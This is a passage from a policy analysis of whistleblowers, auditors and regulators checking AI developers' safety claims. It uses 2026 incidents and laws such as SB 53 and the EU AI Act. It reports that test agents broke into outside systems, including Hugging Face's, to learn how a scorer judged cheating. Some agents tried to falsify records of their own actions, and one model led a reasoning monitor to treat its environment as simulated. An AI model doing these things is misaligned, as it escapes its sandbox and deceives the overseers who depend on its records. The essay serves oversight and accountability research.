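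A regulator could also check some claims by AI developers. It could compare the amount of computing power a developer reports with the cloud company's bills, or check the test logs to see whether the developer ran a certain test before release. It could repeat a published benchmark if the developer had kept the version of the model that was tested, along with the instructions and tools used in the test.

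Other claims have no accepted measure. Whether "this model does not substantially help someone make a biological weapon" is true depends on who is asking, what they already know and how much help counts as substantial. Even a test score depends on choices that experts may dispute, such as the answer format that made o3 look no better than o1 on SecureBio's virology test. A second evaluator who gets a different result may have exposed a false claim or just used a different method.

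This would make it risky to copy Gujarat's accuracy pay. If the second evaluator's result isn't clearly closer to the truth than the first's, the scheme rewards evaluators for agreeing with each other, which is the weakness of peer prediction. Evaluators would have reason to use the most conventional test, even if they believed a new one would reveal more. Regulators could reduce this risk by fixing the method in advance, but a developer could then train its model to do well on that method.

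The small number of developers is another difficulty. Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. If a developer made five major releases a year and a regulator retested each with a probability of 20%, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the regulator retested none of them. Checking a random sample of claims from every system card would avoid such gaps, though the sample could still miss a misleading claim.

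Whistleblowers also need clear standards. An employee who sees a false invoice to the government can usually explain what is wrong with it, while one who thinks a safety test was too easy may be describing a reasonable disagreement among colleagues. Beri and Baker note that employees may struggle to tell whether a system they are developing is potentially high-risk before anyone has released or used it. They therefore suggest that an AI whistleblower office include advisers who could help employees decide whether they have reasonable grounds for a report.

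## How AI developers' accounts compare with what outsiders found

Danish tax inspectors and the engineering colleges in Gujarat could check what people reported against an independent measurement. The closest equivalent for AI developers comes from several incidents in 2026 in which AI models got into computer systems without permission. In the best-documented cases, someone was testing the models' hacking ability at the time. Victims and outside evaluators gave their own accounts of some incidents, which readers can compare with the developers' accounts. The cases are few and aren't a random sample, so they show how a developer's account can be wrong but not how often.

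### Who spoke first

Three outside organisations appear repeatedly. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Redwood Research is an AI safety group that worked with METR on one investigation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models.

| What happened | First public account | When the developer knew | When the developer spoke | What outsiders contributed |
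|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | 21 July | METR and Redwood found a different motive and attempts to alter records |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, 30 July | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search |
| A Claude model entered outside systems, January | Anthropic, 9 September | August or early September | 9 September | Anthropic found the missed records while preparing files for METR |
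| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during an AISI test | AISI, 4 August | By 4 August | By 31 August | AISI ran the test and reported the incident |

Other cases came out in the same months. Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed events from May after the Wall Street Journal reported them. OpenAI learned in August that a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did.

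The Hugging Face case shows that there may be no single point at which a developer knew about a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service. The responders took the service offline, and hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp at the time how much the agents were communicating. Some employees had seen warning signs about eight weeks before the company's first public statement.

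Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed the break-in on an autonomous AI agent but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. It began to suspect its own agents after a 19 July alert about activity inside its systems. The two companies compared findings on 20 July, and the evidence matched. OpenAI made the matter public the next day.

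In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion but didn't mention the earlier warnings. It said the agents had been looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, the hacking test they had been set. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. At least 20% of the agents studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials.

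The two explanations have different implications for safety. An agent that steals an answer key has cheated on a test, while one that tries to falsify its own record threatens the evidence that any later investigation would need.

Outsiders also backed up some of what OpenAI had said. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's forensic report in late July supported OpenAI's claim that the models had not acted with malicious intent. But OpenAI had contributed to that report, so the support was not fully independent.

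### A search that began with someone else's disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its test records on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's statement. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

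Six weeks later, on 9 September, Anthropic had to correct this account when it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had left out the records of that incident, and staff came across them in August while putting together files for METR.

Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended), because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Anthropic accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

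Most of the corrections in these cases made the developer look worse. If the first accounts had merely been hasty, some corrections should have made the developer look better, and one arguably did. OpenAI first described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it was a research prototype never meant for release. But OpenAI made that correction itself, and the terms of the outside investigation kept Wijk and colleagues from examining whether the prototype might have contributed indirectly to released models, for instance by generating training data. The pattern is still only weak evidence that first accounts lean in the developer's favour, because outsiders look mainly for problems and so are more likely to find errors that flattered the developer.

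Nothing in the Hugging Face or Anthropic accounts shows that a developer lied. The longest delays came before anyone had put the facts together. A penalty for lying can't make developers disclose facts they haven't discovered, and it could discourage them from looking, since a company can't lie about what it hasn't found. Outside attention seems to have helped by giving developers a reason to look, an effect the earlier theory leaves out.

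### Reading what the developer publishes

Outsiders with only the published account can notice gaps in it but can't fill them. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the three incidents and got a reply two weeks later. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the company had not fully answered most of them, including whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later. It is unclear whether the company knew about it when it replied to him, because it has said only that it found the missing records in August.

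Casar also objected to Anthropic's July assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents, writing that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. In its September post, Anthropic reported that it had tested several safeguards and found that those on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. This account is more informative than the July assurance and less flattering to Anthropic. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least part of its analysis.

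### Testing the model

Evaluators with access to a model can discover behaviour that no document mentions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that AISI reported such a case on 4 August. During a hacking test, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

This kind of reporting depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, which it could not have obtained as an ordinary customer. Developers can also refuse access. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from AISI before release.

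Evaluators may also have mistakes to hide. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by an outside evaluation firm, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet, and neither had noticed. An evaluator that notices a problem like this is in much the same position as the liars in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment, because reporting it would expose the evaluator's own failure too. AISI was in this position with Mythos 5, and it reported the incident even though it had happened in AISI's own test.

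A developer and an outside tester can agree on a model's scores but interpret them differently. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software, which doesn't favour any company's models, and 99.9% on software that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long stretches of information. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

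As with OpenAI's virology scores, both numbers are true, and ARC Prize helped readers by publishing both and explaining the difference. Someone choosing between models needs a like-for-like comparison, while a customer who plans to use OpenAI's own tools may care more about the 99.9%. On a test of a dangerous skill, a regulator would also want the higher score, because it shows what the model can do with good support, but the developer would have reason to emphasize the lower one.

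### Reading the logs

METR and Redwood had much deeper access at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company over three visits, spoke at some depth with nine researchers, and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They could use this material to reconstruct what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, which nobody could have learned by testing a released model.

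OpenAI limited outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover questions such as whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

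The investigators' findings also depended on which records they had. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 records from a broader search, some of which the investigators already had. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. Like the sender in one version of the Nottingham card game, OpenAI had chosen what to show, but it also helped correct the problem.

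To test whether the final set of records was complete, the team randomly sampled 100 messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the message-board activity in the period. This was a good check for missing records, but the messages also came from OpenAI, so it would not have revealed anything missing from both the records and the messages.

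Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, and no human could have read everything in the time available. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have. Anthropic likewise used Claude to search for incidents involving Claude. An outsider with access to logs may therefore still depend on the developer's own product to interpret them.

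OpenAI and the outside team published separate reports on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so theirs was a second account of some of the same events, not an audit of the first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it had given the agents and examples of the messages they had left one another. The outside report quoted many of those messages. It did not reproduce the prompt, but explained that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one permitted way of solving each task.

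### Who could edit the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some figures and some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they had noted it.

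METR's team was also unusually frank about its incentives. METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the analysis. But its work depends on good relationships with developers, and the team worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. The team admitted that this concern had influenced its drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. The prospect of future access can therefore influence investigators as bribes do in the earlier theory, even if the developer offers nothing.

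Anthropic's arrangements with METR varied. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. This time METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

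A reporter with access to more confidential material may reach a better-founded conclusion but be able to publish less of the evidence, which makes the conclusion harder for readers to check. The October review and the November assessment dealt with different subjects, so we can't tell from them how strong this tendency is, but it probably isn't limited to Anthropic.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their work, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. That may well be true, but a developer hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. Readers have to rely on METR's statement that it has described every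 redaction important to its conclusions.

It is also hard to tell which findings Anthropic would have preferred to remove. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. This might alarm a regulator, but investors might have welcomed it, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that same month. Outsiders can't repeat METR's calculation because it relies partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which includes scores for models it had not released.

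Some disagreements between METR and Anthropic have become public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) identified minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suggested there might be more.

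For that earlier report, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions, one from February and one from March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. METR did something similar in May with another Anthropic risk report. This practice could be valuable because readers rarely see how a developer's account changed while a reporter was examining it. The changes may have had other causes, but a series of such paired reviews would be better evidence of a reporter's influence than a single finished report.

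### Candour, or getting ahead of the news

Comparisons like these can't include false accounts that nobody has exposed. Anthropic's two searches do allow a rough estimate of how many incidents it has still missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish appear in both, the estimated total is

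$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Anthropic's first search found three incidents. Its second covered about 481 million records and found four, including the original three. This gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none remain to be found. But the formula assumes that the searches were independent. Anthropic ran both, AI did much of the reading each time, and by the second search Anthropic already knew about all four incidents. Both searches could easily have missed an incident for the same reason, as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account shows. Anthropic claimed only that it had found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

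Nobody can observe what developers would have said without scrutiny. The experiment in Gujarat had a comparison group, but in 2026 there was no group of similar AI developers operating without scrutiny from victims, journalists and evaluators.

Anthropic's July disclosure is probably the best evidence that scrutiny makes developers more candid. The organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could apparently have kept quiet at little risk. OpenAI also revealed the damaging warnings from May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put them in its headline, but its source was OpenAI's own report.

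A sceptic could answer that the developers disclosed only what was likely to come out anyway. By the day before OpenAI went public, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Google confirmed the events of May only after a newspaper reported them. The records of Anthropic's fourth incident were about to go to METR, which might have found the incident. Even in July, Anthropic could expect people to ask whether its models had done what OpenAI's did. OpenAI's employees could have told a journalist about the warnings in May.

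Both readings fit the deterrence condition. When a developer gives an outsider its logs, the detection probability q rises for everything in them, and disclosing a problem becomes safer than hoping nobody finds it. The readings differ on whether developers will also disclose problems from periods and systems that no outsider will examine. They should if scrutiny makes them more candid in general, but if they are only disclosing what they expect an outsider to report anyway, their disclosures should stop roughly where the outsider's access stops.

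OpenAI also disclosed the May warnings and the agents' activity inside its own systems, although both were outside the period it had set for METR and Redwood. This is only modest evidence for the more generous reading, because many employees knew about the events and could have leaked them. A regulator could run a better test by choosing which weeks and systems an outsider would examine only after the developer had published its account. The developer would then have to write the account without knowing which parts would be checked.

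## What current rules give reporters: access, protection, pay and penalties

In most of the 2026 cases, outsiders saw a developer's records only because the developer agreed. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now give some reporters and regulators rights that don't depend on the developer's consent. The California and New York laws do more for employees and regulators than for outside testers, and their fines alone are too small to deter a profitable lie.

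### The rules as they stand in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers "frontier" developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. It also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.

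California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organizations. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

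New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

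On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the AI Act over developers of general-purpose models, including the power to fine them.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Other arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

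| Arrangement and main reporter | What the reporter can see | Who gets the report | What can follow | Who pays or can hurt the reporter | Check on false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety employees | What they see at work | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Employer pays wages; law bans retaliation; no reward | Reporter needs reasonable cause; only the Attorney General can seek the penalty |
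| SB 813 and AB 1405: auditors | What the developer shows them | The developer | Audit can count as evidence in court | Developer may choose and pay | State can end an auditor's status |
| RAISE Act: the developer itself | Its own records | Department of Financial Services | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer reports on itself | Attorney General has to seek the penalty |
| EU AI Act: the Commission's experts, and employees | Documents and the model; what employees see at work | AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission picks its experts; law bans retaliation; no reward | Penalties for employees who knowingly report falsehoods |
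| White House accord and embedded evaluators | What the company allows | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty | Company can end the arrangement | Depends on the agreement |

### What an employee can report

SB 53's new protections apply only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who finds a suppressed test result while doing other work may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a legal violation, but the engineer would lack SB 53's extra protection for reporting a grave danger that may not break any law. Contractors, including many people who test models for a living, don't qualify either, because legislators removed them from an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

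Employees can report materially misleading statements as well as false ones, because SB 53 bans both. A system card could therefore violate the law even if every sentence in it were true. But the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A system card that exaggerated a model's accuracy on medical questions would usually fall outside the ban.

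The ban also exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. OpenAI's virology score for o3 would probably have qualified, since SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. Omissions are even harder to challenge, because a developer has to summarize only the assessments that its framework calls for, and it writes the framework itself and may leave a test out.

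An employee who thinks a biology test was too easy may have no violation to report if colleagues can reasonably defend the test. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer broke the law. But the employee may know only that the test couldn't have detected a danger, which isn't the same as having reason to believe there is one.

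SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not those who speak to a journalist or an outside evaluator. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests. The yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymized totals, so customers won't be able to tell from them which developer's employees complained.

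Within those limits, the protection is fairly strong. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Courts can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. These rules make it riskier for a developer to carry out a threat of retaliation.

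Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the reporter monthly updates and, every quarter, share the reports with directors and officers other than those accused in them. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the protected internal channel and the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace.

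The EU's rules are broader. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The directive protects people who report acts that are technically lawful but defeat the purpose of a rule. Such acts could include a developer publishing a safety report that is accurate but misleading, though it is uncertain how a court would treat this. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example after the authorities have failed to act on a report.

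The RAISE Act has no section heading on whistleblowers in the amendment published by the New York State Senate. Employees in New York would have to rely mainly on the state's general labour law.

### Incidents that injure nobody

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

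Three of the law's four kinds of incident require harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The known intrusions of 2026 injured nobody, so a developer could argue that most of them were not reportable. Agents' attempts to alter their own records might fall into the fourth category, but lawyers could dispute whether those attempts had increased catastrophic risk.

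New York's law gives developers less time. The version before the March amendments had a 72-hour reporting window, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, text as of July), would cover more incidents. According to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, developers would have to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a model's deception of its developer, and any loss of control, even if no harm followed. The commentary takes this to require a report within 72 hours whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. Under that reading, the Hugging Face intrusion would clearly have been reportable.

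### Who chooses the auditor

Under SB 813, a verification organization may take payment from the developer it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, although the developer can still hire someone else next time. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years if its findings are mild. If its findings are critical, it still gets this year's fee but risks losing $800,000 in later profit. Plants in Gujarat had similar leverage over their auditors.

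SB 813 also gives developers a reason to want a favourable audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognized standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer worried about lawsuits may then hire an auditor it would otherwise have avoided, but it still gains by picking a lenient one.

The state can suspend or end an organization's status for misrepresentations in its audit reports or for conflicts of interest that impair its independence. It must first learn that an audit was wrong to use this power. The organizations' yearly reports to the state must describe their methods and any changes in funding, but don't have to include findings about particular developers. The law also doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

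AB 1405 adds a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct, and it bars auditors from taking on an audit if a financial interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards still has a reason to be lenient. The auditor must give the finished report to the company, but the law's official summary includes no duty to publish it.

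The EU comes closer to removing the developer's choice. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A scientific panel of outside experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. But the Commission doesn't have to test every model, so a developer may reasonably expect its model to go untested.

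PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* summarizes a US federal bill that appears to be the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require annual third-party audits by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses under conflict-of-interest rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

Embedded evaluators could see more than a California auditor is entitled to see, and they might notice missing records sooner than investigators who visit after an incident. But a company that disliked the findings of embedded evaluators, or of the White House accord's external auditors, could withdraw its invitation without breaking a law.

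### What the penalties can deter

Suppose a false account brings a developer 50 million, in dollars or euros, perhaps by letting it release a model a few weeks early. The earlier deterrence condition gives the share of lies that reporters would have to catch:

$$q \ge \frac{V}{V+L}$$

This assumes that a developer who is exposed also loses the gain, for instance because the regulator blocks the release. If the developer keeps the gain and only pays the fine, the condition is q ≥ V/L.

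| Maximum penalty | L, in millions | Detection needed if exposure removes the gain | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 1 | 98% | Not possible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | 3 | 94% | Not possible |
| SB 53, earlier draft | 10 | 83% | Not possible |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, later violation | 30 | 63% | Not possible |
| EU AI Act, turnover of 20 billion | 600 | 7.7% | 8.3% |

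The Assembly's analysis gives the earlier $10 million maximum for SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's figures before and after the amendment. The New York rows apply only if a false account counts as a violation.

The last column describes California better, because SB 53's penalty clause allows a fine but gives no power to stop a release. Even if every lie were discovered, a developer that gained $50 million by lying and paid a $1 million fine would be $49 million ahead. The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, so several misleading statements in one system card might add up. But to cancel the gain, the state would have to prove 50 violations and win the full penalty for each.

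SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause applies only to those with revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before reaching that threshold.

The European figure is also a maximum. A fine of 60 million, a tenth as much, would deter lying only if at least 45% of lies were detected when exposure removed the gain, or 83% when the developer kept it. If a lie were worth 1 billion and the developer could keep the gain, even a fine of 600 million would not deter it. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. A misleading system card on the developer's website doesn't automatically count, but it could if it also breached one of the Act's other duties.

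These calculations leave out some strong reasons to be honest. If exposure cost a developer $200 million in lost business on top of California's fine, detecting about 25% of lies would be enough to deter lying, even if the developer kept what it gained from the lie. People harmed by a model could also sue, and might use a false safety claim as evidence. Some of the staff who write system cards may dislike lying.

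SB 53 makes little use of the strongest of these deterrents, lost business, because customers can't punish a developer for something they never hear about. Employees' reports and incident reports stay confidential unless officials act on them publicly. Publicity arguably matters more when fines are small, because deterrence then has to come mostly from lost business.

None of the laws in force pays reporters, and paying them a share of SB 53's penalty would hardly help. If exposure would cost a developer its gain of 50 million plus a fine of 1 million, it would spend up to 51 million to keep an employee quiet, while the employee's reward could not exceed 1 million. A 30% share of the maximum European fine in the example would be 180 million. An employee who could show that a developer had misled its investors might do better to report to the SEC, which already pays rewards.

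### The case for stronger reporting duties

Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". They recommend whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside evaluators who test models in good faith (a "safe harbour"), and a system for reporting harm after release. They take no position on any particular bill. Part of their argument is that even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent every serious failure, so governments need a way to learn about those that occur.

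SB 53 adopted the first recommendation and part of the third. It has no safe harbour, so it doesn't protect an outsider who breaks a developer's terms of use to check a safety claim. Developers have to say how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but they could lawfully say that none were involved.

The legislature's findings support mandatory reports. By 2025 the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A shared duty to report also removes one reason to stay silent, because when reporting is voluntary, a developer that discloses bad news looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

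To protect employees further, Beri and Baker suggest letting AI whistleblowers report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and making foreign whistleblowers eligible for a special US visa. An employee whose right to stay in the country depends on the job has more to lose from dismissal than a citizen does.

With stronger reporting duties, a regulator can learn about lies even if penalties remain low. A developer that expects to gain 50 million from a lie and pay 1 million in penalties may keep lying, but a regulator who hears about it can still warn customers or tighten the rules. Getting the developer to tell the truth probably requires larger penalties, a power to block releases, or enough publicity to cost it business.

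### Cost and the lack of standards

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the state agency's estimate that running the registry in an earlier version of the bill would cost California $5 million to $10 million a year. Covering that would take five to ten maximum SB 53 penalties a year. Auditors will pay registration fees and will presumably pass at least some of the cost on to their clients.

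Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. If one company with $500 million in revenue paid for the whole registry, it would spend at most 2% of that revenue. The cost of preparing for audits could matter more to small companies, which is a reason to set thresholds by revenue, as California and New York do. SB 813 also requires the state to accept, as far as practicable, audits that companies have commissioned for similar purposes.

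The California Chamber of Commerce had a different complaint about AB 1405. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements.

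Both have a point, since AI auditors have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors apply. A state registration number could make a poor audit look official. California has partly addressed this by scheduling the criteria for verification organizations a year ahead of the registry. But SB 813 requires the working groups that help develop those criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers would benefit from tests that are easy to pass.

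### Leaked secrets and false flags

A report about a model may reveal how the company trained it or how to defeat its safeguards. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on trade secrecy and whistleblowing, gives more attention to the opposite danger, that secrecy can keep the public from examining software that harms people. Katyal cites Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his confidentiality agreements when he revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had used data from Facebook profiles.

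SB 53 protects secrets mainly by limiting who sees them. Officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report to other parts of government. Developers may redact the documents they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Federal law also protects people who give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation. These rules make a harmful leak less likely, but they keep most of the evidence from the public.

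When duties are vague, reporters and developers may honestly disagree about whether a developer broke the rules. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). SB 53 requires reporters to have reasonable cause and lets only the Attorney General seek penalties, so an employee's mistaken report can start an inquiry but can't impose a fine.

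False flags matter more when the penalty is larger. Suppose an honest account is also worth 50 million, and a successful false flag costs the developer that sum plus the fine. With a fine of 1 million, the developer gains on average from giving an honest account unless more than 98% of such accounts end in a fine. With a fine of 600 million, the limit falls to 7.7%. The European maximum can deter lies even when reporters catch few of them, but it requires regulators to be much more careful not to punish honest developers.

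Larger rewards under the False Claims Act don't seem to have attracted more worthless lawsuits, which is mildly reassuring. But honest mistakes could well be more common in reports about AI, because the standards are less clear.

### Developers that record less

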